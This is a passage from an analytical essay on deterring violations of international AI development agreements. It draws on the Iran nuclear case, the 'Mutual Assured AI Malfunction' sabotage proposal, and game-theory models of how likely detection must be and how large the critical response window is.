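Sanctions had more effect on Iran, at least for a time. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces the case from 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors confirmed violations, but the agency could only report them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions from 2006. Iran at first kept expanding its program, from fewer than 200 centrifuges to about 19,000 in 2013. In 2012, much stronger American and European sanctions on its oil and banks cut its oil exports by more than half.

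Under the nuclear deal that followed in 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%) and admitted inspectors. In return, most of the sanctions ended. The economic pressure had helped produce a verified limit, though negotiators also made a concession by letting Iran keep some enrichment.

In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. The United States objected that the deal was too weak and did not cover missiles or Iran's role in regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to break them as the sanctions intensified. Iran, the weaker side, was gradually defecting in turn. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The renewed sanctions did great economic harm, but Iran had already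 suffered them while complying, so it had little to gain from further restraint.

The deal had an unusual clause that prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If any party to the deal reported a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China refused to recognize them. The threat of renewed sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60%, and CNN later found signs that Iran was rebuilding its ballistic missile program despite the restored ban (Tawfeeq, 2025, *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*).

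States had already used force by the time the sanctions returned. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed the sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. The physical damage has lasted. In October 2026, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

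But the strikes also greatly reduced what inspectors could see. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The agency doesn't know what has become of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

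The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war has killed at least 8,000 people and driven up oil prices, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. In June Grossi said a preliminary agreement between Washington and Tehran gave his inspectors access, but Tehran suggested key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to Iran International's *Iran intentions not enough without strong inspections, IAEA chief says* (2026). Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr power plant in September, but in November it still refused to open the bombed sites, and American and Iranian forces were still attacking each other in the Gulf.

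Military force set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but made it much harder to verify what remained. An AI agreement would probably fare worse after an attack, because model weights are easier to hide from inspectors than uranium, which has to be enriched kilogram by kilogram. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly released models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Hidden copies could survive any bombing, so an attack meant to keep a model out of a violator's hands has to come before the training run ends.

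### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

International law forbids the use of force as a countermeasure, but some strategists expect states to use it anyway if a rival nears a decisive lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work). Because each state expects this, none should find the attempt worthwhile.

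*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating steps a state could take to sabotage a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, to find out how far the project has come and where its machines are. The next is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the training data or weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and its owner may not know why. If that fails, the attacker can openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or the power plants that supply it. Physical attacks on data centers come after that, though the paper considers them probably unnecessary. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI, at which point the dispute becomes an ordinary crisis between armed powers.

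States have some experience with milder forms of force, such as covert sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and within about a year it was enriching more uranium than before. The sabotage delayed the program without stopping it or starting a war, which is roughly the result MAIM is meant to produce. For an AI project, a delay of a few months might be enough, or it might make little difference.

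*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage would work. No major power could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so each would have a very strong motive to interfere. Each would also have the means, because frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the best chips depend on a fragile supply chain. Protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that a state doing it would lose ground to its competitors. The threat could work even if an attack couldn't be traced, because a government deciding whether to start a project has to consider sabotage from anyone.

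This is deterrence by denial, in which the violator loses what it was trying to gain and the attacker need not punish it further. Under a treaty, a Verifier could sabotage the other side's forbidden run instead of defecting in turn by starting its own, and the limit would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would not accept a halt in AI development without a way to detect violations and deny violators the benefits. Barnett agrees that a halt may need military enforcement in extreme cases. He worries that leaders might refuse to commit to it, but expects that leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI would usually follow through.

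### Would the threat of sabotage hold?

A government might start a forbidden project even if it expected sabotage, because the penalty is so mild. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observed that halting a program costs a state essentially the same as losing it to an attack, namely the program. David Abecassis made a similar objection. Suppose success is worth G to the violator, a sabotaged project costs it L, and the attack succeeds with probability p. Then the attempt pays on average as long as

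(1 − p) × G > p × L,

and sabotage deters it only if p is greater than G / (G + L). If success is worth nine times the loss, the attack must be more than 90% certain to work. A prize as large as lasting military dominance would call for something closer to certainty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful against a state that wasn't deterred. Small early attacks would show that larger ones could follow, and the state would have to divert money from research to protection. If it kept hardening its facilities and refusing to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would persist regardless of the consequences. Their answer is more persuasive about slowing a project than about deterring one. Against Breakout, a violation meant to gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond, slowing the project may be enough only if the attacker has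 a better plan for using the time it gains.

Critics have also asked what would trigger an attack. MAIM's proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objected that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. The grid's survival is weak evidence, since rivals may have had no reason to attack it. A treaty could set a clearer threshold, such as a limit on training compute. But Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that most leading AI companies are working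 toward an intelligence recursion. A government might therefore have to threaten a rival over something its own companies were doing.

The facilities might also be hard to find. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM's proponents overestimate how much states can see of each other's progress. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centers, which helps attackers as much as inspectors, but Barnett lists several ways that could change. Governments could stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect or keep them in military data centers, and better distributed training methods could spread one run over many small sites. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so after training there may be no large target left. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict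 more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that an attacker would know where to strike.

If a state protects its project well enough against spies and hackers, its rivals are left with missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard as an unstable basis for deterrence. The MAIM proposal recommends that states not protect their projects this heavily. But the same security measures protect a company's models from theft, and few governments would want their most valuable models left open to foreign hackers.

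In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether a rival would need to attack. A state that had fallen behind might stay competitive by stealing the leading model, and it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to retaliate. He and his co-author Oscar Delaney also note that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford is right, a government would have little reason to risk a war over a violation it could survive.

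The danger of war is greatest when the target has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the attacker acts first to disable a threat. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's complaint that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't settle how the target would respond. The target could sabotage the attacker's own data centers, leaving both countries with damaged AI industries. It could also attack satellites, ports or military bases, and the attacker would have to accept the loss or strike again. The American warning about destructive cyberattacks applies here too. The escalation ladder includes an open attack on the power plants that supply a data center. If that attack also cut power to a city, it would come close to the kind of act that Hendrycks and Khoja think nuclear threats have so far deterred.

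Attacks on a nuclear power's territory do not always lead to catastrophe. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days. Ukraine destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers on the ground that June, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But neither case threatened the target's access to a technology it expected to decide the balance of power, and neither was a direct conflict between the United States and China.

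In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied attacks on China's nuclear facilities to keep it from getting the bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. Although China had no nuclear weapons yet and the United States had thousands, Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month. It now has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so bombing a Chinese data center to enforce an AI agreement would be much riskier than the attack Johnson rejected.

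## How can the threat to defect in turn deter cheating?

A government that would not risk bombing a rival's data centers could still respond to a forbidden training run with one of its own. It would not need a court, allies or access to the rival's territory. The threat to do this can deter cheating if an open race would leave the cheater worse off than it was under the agreement. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to calculate how much worse off the cheater must be, and how likely inspectors must be to catch it, for the threat to work.

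### One round without inspectors

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit training compute, and each must decide whether to comply or cheat without seeing what the other does. Each state ends up with one of four payoffs:

- T, if it cheats while the other complies and so has the only forbidden model
- C, if both comply
- R, if both cheat, which amounts to an open race
- S, if it complies while the other cheats

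The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is the highest payoff, followed by C, R and S. The table shows one state's payoffs, using numbers from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the game. Axelrod and most textbooks write R (for "reward") for the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is C here, and P (for "punishment") for the payoff from mutual defection, which is R here.

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
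|---|---|---|
| **This state complies** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **This state cheats** | T = 5 | R = 1 |

If the other state complies, a state gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If the other state cheats, it gets 1 by cheating and nothing by complying. Cheating is better either way, so a state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would comply. The other state faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1, though both could have had 3 by complying.

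### Why repetition helps

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. They had two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, play it a hundred times in a row, and the two often cooperated. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before, so a player who cheats in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

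This reasoning holds only if the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by cheating in it. They then have no reason to comply in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. An arms agreement with a fixed end date and no prospect of renewal has this weakness in theory, but Alchian and Williams cooperated for much of their game even though they knew when it would end.

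In a repeated game, mutual compliance can be an equilibrium if nobody knows which round is the last and both players care enough about the future. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This is one case of the folk theorem in game theory, which also covers many other outcomes. Racing in every round is always an equilibrium too, so two states that expect each other to race can still end up racing.

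The idea that enemies could use this logic on purpose entered arms control around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote of "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies". Jervis quotes the passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and treats the claim behind it as the fundamental postulate of arms control, namely that hostile states almost always share important military interests. The claim surprised people at the time because American experts tended to see disarmament and military policy as separate or even opposed. In the notation used here, the postulate is that C is higher than R for both sides. Otherwise, neither would lose anything by going back to a race, so threatening one would not deter cheating.

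Jervis also observes that threats and promises must be contingent on the other side's behavior. A threat to race has the same weakness as the American chip controls if the rival expects a race whether or not it complies.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose the game repeats with no known end, and inspectors catch a cheating state with probability q in each period. A period is the time the other state needs to complete a round of inspections and respond to what it finds. The cheating state gets T in every period up to and including the one in which it is caught. From the next period on, both states race permanently.

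The calculation also needs a discount factor, δ, the weight a government gives to a payoff one period away compared with the same payoff now. A δ of 0.9 could describe an impatient government, or a patient one that sees a 10% chance each period that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason.

Complying forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − δ). Call the value of cheating V. The cheat collects T now, and in the next period it is either in a permanent race or undetected and back where it started:

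V = T + δ × [q × R / (1 − δ) + (1 − q) × V]

Solving for V, and requiring compliance to be worth at least as much, gives the condition for deterrence:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / [δ(C − R)]

A state gains T − C by cheating for one period. If it is caught, it loses C − R in every later period, which adds up to δ(C − R) / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if the gain is no larger than q times this loss. With C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.9, the loss from getting caught is 18.

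| Payoff from unanswered cheating (T) | Gain per period (T − C) | Detection probability needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 22 | 1.22 (impossible) |

When T is 5, a cheating state risks 18 to gain 2, so a one-in-nine chance of being caught in each period is enough to deter it. Even mediocre inspections can therefore deter cheating. But a state that cheated anyway would go undetected for nine periods on average, and the other side would get S throughout. A detection rate high enough to deter a government that calculates correctly may therefore give poor protection against one that miscalculates.

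When T is 12, the gain from cheating is half the loss from a permanent race, and inspectors need at least an even chance of catching the cheat in each period. When T is 25, the gain is 22, which is larger than the loss. A state would then cheat even if it were sure of getting caught after one period, so better inspections can't deter it. With these numbers, deterrence fails whenever T is above 21.

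Negotiators could still raise C by giving both sides more from the agreement, such as shared access to safe models, or try to shorten the period. If the other side could detect and answer violations twice as fast, and the gains from cheating built up evenly, a detection probability of about 0.6 in each shorter period would deter cheating even with a T of 25. Shorter periods would not help if cheating could produce a decisive lead all at once.

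Deterrence depends on patience as well as inspection. With T at 5 and δ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the loss from getting caught falls from 18 to 2, and the threat deters cheating only if detection is certain. A leader who expects to leave office soon, or who thinks the agreement is about to fall apart anyway, might discount the future this heavily.

The q in the condition is the chance of catching the violation that a state would choose. Baker and colleagues reason that a Prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so a verification regime is roughly as good as its weakest part. They set aside the possibility of combining small violations of several kinds. Inspectors might have a 90% chance of catching a large run in declared data centers, as in Shavit's scheme, but if they had only a 5% chance of finding a hidden data center, q would be about 0.05, which is too low to deter even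 the cheat with a T of 5.

The condition also has to hold for each state separately. The threat to defect in turn works best against the state that is behind, because a state that expects to win an open race has a higher R and so less to fear from one. If the leader has an R of 2 instead of 1, the leader loses 9 instead of 18 by getting caught, and inspectors need twice the detection rate to deter it.

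### Tit for Tat

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the harshest response to a violation is to defect in every later round, which between states would mean an AI race that never ends. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Around 1980, Axelrod tested it against milder strategies by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random each played every other program, and a copy of itself, for 200 rounds. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

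Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries from amateurs and professionals who all knew the results of the first. Tit for Tat won again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod lists four properties that tended to make a program successful: not defecting first, retaliating when the other side defected without cause, forgiving after retaliating, and behaving clearly enough for the other side to adapt.

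The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can sustain cooperation without any authority above the players, but they are a limited guide for governments. Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. It won by doing well with many different partners, whereas a government in an AI race has one main rival and may care a great deal about being ahead of it. Researchers who later reanalyzed the first tournament found that the result also depended on its design, on how Axelrod measured success and on the payoffs he chose. Axelrod's programs always knew what the other side had just done, while inspectors can be wrong.

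Forgiveness also weakens the deterrent. Suppose a caught cheat faces a race for only five periods before both sides return to compliance. With the earlier numbers, getting caught lowers its payoff by about 7.4 instead of 18. Inspectors would need a detection probability of 0.27 instead of 0.11 to deter a cheat with a T of 5, and even certain detection would not deter one with a T of 12. A government that shortens its retaliation gives up some deterrence for a chance of saving the agreement.

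Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, applied this work to diplomacy. He observed that states manage some cooperation without a common government, and that whatever produces it has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. He distinguished specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which states keep to shared standards without counting each favor. Defecting in turn is specific reciprocity, and a compute limit seems well suited to it because both sides can measure a violation and the response in the same unit. However, two training runs of equal size may not produce equally useful models.

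### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, applies this argument to treaties. An outside enforcer could make players cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty has no such enforcer, so it must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in its own interest to comply and to punish any party that doesn't.

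The second requirement is harder to meet. Punishment usually hurts the state that imposes it as well, and larger punishments hurt it more. Deterring a state that is strongly tempted to cheat therefore takes a large punishment, which a government is least likely to carry out. Barrett concludes that states often find it hardest to cooperate where they have most to gain from it. An AI agreement could well be such a case, since the advantages that make a forbidden model dangerous to other states also make it tempting to train.

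Another objection to grim trigger is that the players can renegotiate. Once a race has begun, each side gets 1 per period but could get 3 by restarting the agreement. A cheat that expects the other side to see this will expect a new offer soon after getting caught, and won't take the threat of a permanent race seriously. Game theorists have found a solution for two players, in which the cheat must comply for a while as the wronged state exceeds the limits, before both return to compliance. The wronged state profits from this stage, so it has no reason to skip it. In an AI agreement, the violator might have to keep to the compute limit while the other side completed a forbidden training run of its own. It's hard to picture Washington or Beijing accepting that, even if the payoffs favored it.

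With three or more players, according to Barrett, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation once the parties can renegotiate. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had earlier used two models of shared natural resources and reached a bleaker result, that treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries are involved. An AI agreement has an advantage as long as only the United States and China can train the most advanced models, but it would lose that advantage as more countries learned to do so.

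Some scholars doubt that treaties need punishments, because states nearly always comply with their treaties even though few specify a penalty. Breaking a treaty also damages a state's reputation, which can make it harder to enter other agreements. But Barrett also considers the possibility that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A limit on the technology that both governments regard as the key to future power would require much more.

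Barrett expects that a treaty able to deter its members from leaving will easily deter smaller violations, because a violator can gain at most what it would get by leaving. This is plausible for pollution, but less so for secret AI projects. A state that openly leaves a compute agreement starts a race at once and gets R, while one that stays in and cheats gets T until others notice. An AI agreement would therefore need inspections even if no member wanted to leave.

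A threat of this kind succeeded in a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs for December 2003 on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win the following year. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes his decision to the threat, which was believable because the EU had an incentive to carry it out.

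The threat ended the violation but had not prevented it. Barrett suspects that the United States broke the rules because the procedure left such a long gap between its tariffs and the European response. In the formula's terms, the United States could count on collecting T for well over a year.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

All of this assumes that a state would prefer to be the only one cheating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reject that assumption for a race to superintelligence. They think such a race is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does. They call this a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and a state races only because it fears the other will.

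In a trust dilemma, C is higher than T, so the deterrence condition holds even when q is zero. Inspectors would still provide assurance, but nobody would need to threaten anything.

Whether a race is one kind of game or the other depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They varied the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

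When both governments expect little harm from racing, the only stable outcome is that both race, and the prisoner's dilemma falls in this range. If they expect more harm, the race can become a trust dilemma, and if they expect still more, each state pauses whatever the other does. The range in which both race is widest when the two are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are. In some of the remaining cases, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races to catch up.

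Fear of catastrophe has a mixed effect on the threat to defect in turn. It lowers R, which gives a cheat more to lose. But if a government fears a race so much that its R falls below its S, it would rather keep complying alone than join one, and its rival would have little reason to believe its threat to race. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements as signs that concern is rising, but these mostly record the views of researchers and the public, and the model depends on the views of governments.

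### How much risk would hold an agreement together?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, built a stability model specifically for AI agreements. Their report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, is about chips with an added security processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, but the model would also apply to other means of verification.

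Two major powers, or blocs, have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the limits as well and an unrestricted race begins. Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth w, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the state that cheated first wins with probability f. Cheating is then worth w × (1 − d) × f, and the agreement is stable if

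w × (1 − d) × f < 1.

In the model, f reflects the speed of detection, so there is no separate detection rate. The value of f is close to one half if the other side notices the cheating at once, and it rises with the cheater's head start.

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that w is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10%. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put w between 2 and 10, and one content with its present position would put it near 1, so they chose a figure in between. For d, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and reason that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race. On these assumptions, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They conclude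 that a perceived catastrophe risk of only about 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

The report's main text states the assumptions slightly differently from the appendix. It describes the value of winning as "≥1.5 times" that of the agreement, which must be a slip for "≤", since a higher value makes cheating more attractive. It also rounds the cheat's chance of winning up to 75%. With that figure, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01 times as much as the agreement, so it barely pays. The appendix gives the level of risk above which cheating never pays as 1 / w, but the stability condition implies 1 − 1 / w. When w is 1.5, the correct level is 33%, not 67%. This correction favors the agreement, since a lower risk is enough to deter cheating.

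Recomputing the condition for other values shows how much it depends on w. The table gives the chance of winning that the first cheat would need to make cheating worthwhile.

| Value of winning (w) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

With w at 1.5, the agreement is fairly stable even if nobody fears a catastrophe, and a 10% risk of one raises the chance of winning that a cheat needs by only seven percentage points. Most of the stability comes from the assumption that governments don't value victory very much. If they value it at three times the present balance of power, a 10% risk is far too small to keep the agreement stable, because a cheat needs only a 37% chance of winning and has a 50% chance even without a head start. In the earlier notation, R is then higher than C, so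 threatening to restart the race doesn't deter cheating. With w at 10, the top of the range that Aarne and Petrie mention, the risk would have to exceed 80% before an even race became worse than the agreement.

They acknowledge that the model oversimplifies by treating defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, since most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the cheat would need a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%. Their general result still holds for a change of this size, though by a smaller margin.

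The model also implies that a state far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning would not join the agreement under the basic assumptions, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above about 17%, or if the trailing state offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

Aarne and Petrie argue that monitoring unrestricted chips can deter cheating better than building the limits into the chips so that they refuse forbidden computations. With built-in limits, a state that secretly learned to disable them could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under monitoring alone, the rival can put its chips to forbidden use as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps the cheat's advantage small. However, the race that followed would be more sudden and more dangerous because the chips would already be unrestricted.

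### What a caught cheat falls back to

The deterrence formula depends most heavily on the assumption that a cheat's payoff falls back to R once it is caught. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model of AI agreements, likewise gives a cheat caught in time the payoff of a contested race. Aarne and Petrie allow for a head start but assume that the other side will respond by racing. Inspectors can't guarantee that the other side will race, or that racing will bring the cheat's payoff down to R. If the wronged government decides that a race is too dangerous, the cheat keeps getting T even after it is caught, and a higher q adds nothing to deterrence.

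Even a prompt response may leave the cheat with a payoff above R, because it still has the forbidden model and whatever its engineers learned from training it. Suppose this head start raises its payoff in the race from 1 to 2.5. Getting caught then lowers its total payoff by 4.5 instead of 18. To deter a cheat with a T of 5, inspectors would need a 44% chance of catching it in each period, four times the earlier figure. No detection rate would deter a cheat with a T of 12.

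## When would the threat come too late or not be believed?

A state considering cheating cares about detection mainly because of how the other side might respond. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then debating a nuclear test ban, and much of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought that even a very high chance of detection would not deter a state that expected to avoid or absorb the reaction. His earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), examined how world opinion and the injured country might react to a violation.

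The threat to defect in turn can fail if the wronged state would respond only after the cheat had gained a decisive lead, or if the cheat expects it not to respond at all.

### Why the wronged state may do little

A government that catches another one cheating may have good reasons to let the matter drop. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, goes back over the reasons in the article:

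- The government may have other long-term policies that seem more promising than responding to a violation that has already happened.
- World opinion may turn against the violator at first, but people soon forget.
- International organizations can help sustain the will to punish, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses.
- The public has to find the evidence authoritative and impartial before it will support penalties.
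- A military response costs money, so taxpayers have to carry a heavier defense burden.
- It can also intensify the arms race that the agreement was meant to restrain.

Most of these would apply to an American president who caught China in a forbidden training run during a trade truce. The violator may also care more about the outcome than the verifier does. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) found this in three of its four historical cases.

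Iklé divided military responses into restorative measures, which return both sides to the military situation they would have had without the agreement, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than that. Defecting in turn is restorative, and he expected it to deter poorly because a cheat gains if nobody notices or responds, and otherwise ends up about where it would have been if it had never signed.

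A state that values mutual compliance (C) more than an open race (R) loses something when the race resumes, even though it is no worse off than before it signed, so the threat of a race can help deter it from cheating. But a state that signed reluctantly, or only to gain time, may value C only slightly more than R, and the threat would then do little to deter it.

Punitive measures would deter such a state better, but the government that takes them must be ready to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. In AI, it would have to race harder than it would have without an agreement.

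### A breakout with a deadline

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI pause and estimates how likely a timely response must be for the pause to hold. A leading state and a follower agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. Either can secretly resume development. The only penalty is that the other state can restart its own program if inspectors discover the violation in time.

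In the previous section's repeated game, a state that cheated could lose its advantage whenever inspectors caught it, but in Gan's model, a state that hides its cheating for long enough completes a breakout. Catching it after that makes no difference. The response window is the time the other side has to respond.

Gan gives each state the same four payoffs. He starts from a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling the most advanced AI. The two states share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe reduces the values of survival and control to zero, but the subtractions still apply.

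| Outcome for one state | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its breakout succeeds (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let q be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat within the response window. The cheat then gets R with probability q and T otherwise. Complying is at least as good if

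qR + (1 − q)T ≤ C,

which means that q must be at least (T − C) / (T − R), or 0.7 / 2.2. This is about 32%.

A one-in-three chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter cheating in this example. But if a state cheats anyway, its breakout succeeds 68% of the time, and the other state is left with 0.6. A government could reasonably refuse to stake its security on a system that would fail to catch two out of three breakouts in time, even if the rival had no reason to attempt one. To rely on the system, it would have to trust that the rival's leaders saw the payoffs the same way.

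To relate q to inspections, Gan assumes that inspectors discover a secret program at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383 / w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret program, but they could still deter a state that needs only 12 months to break out.

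### What the two states will pay for monitoring

In the model, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27 times m. Neither state will accept a reduction larger than its gain from having an agreement instead of a race, which is C − R, or 1.5. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month.

Deterrence sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the states' willingness to pay sets a maximum. The minimum rises as the window gets shorter. The two meet when the window is

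0.383 / (1.5 / 27) = 6.89 months,

which Gan calls the critical window. If a cheat can break out faster than this, the monitoring that would deter it costs more than the agreement is worth, and both states would rather race.

With the same figures, the maximum level of monitoring and a 12-month window would give inspectors about a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. Raising that to 90%, the standard that Shavit used to illustrate his inspection scheme, would cost each state about 5.2, or three and a half times its gain from the agreement. The states in this example can therefore afford enough monitoring to deter each other, but not enough to keep them safe if deterrence fails.

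The cost figure is an assumption, and inspection may be cheap. Shavit thought a few hundred inspectors might be enough for all the chips in the world. A government may worry more about what inspectors could learn about its military and its companies than about the expense. Gan leaves this risk out of the game, though he cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten security.

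### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, there is less to pick up, so the follower has to rely more on its own research, which is slower.

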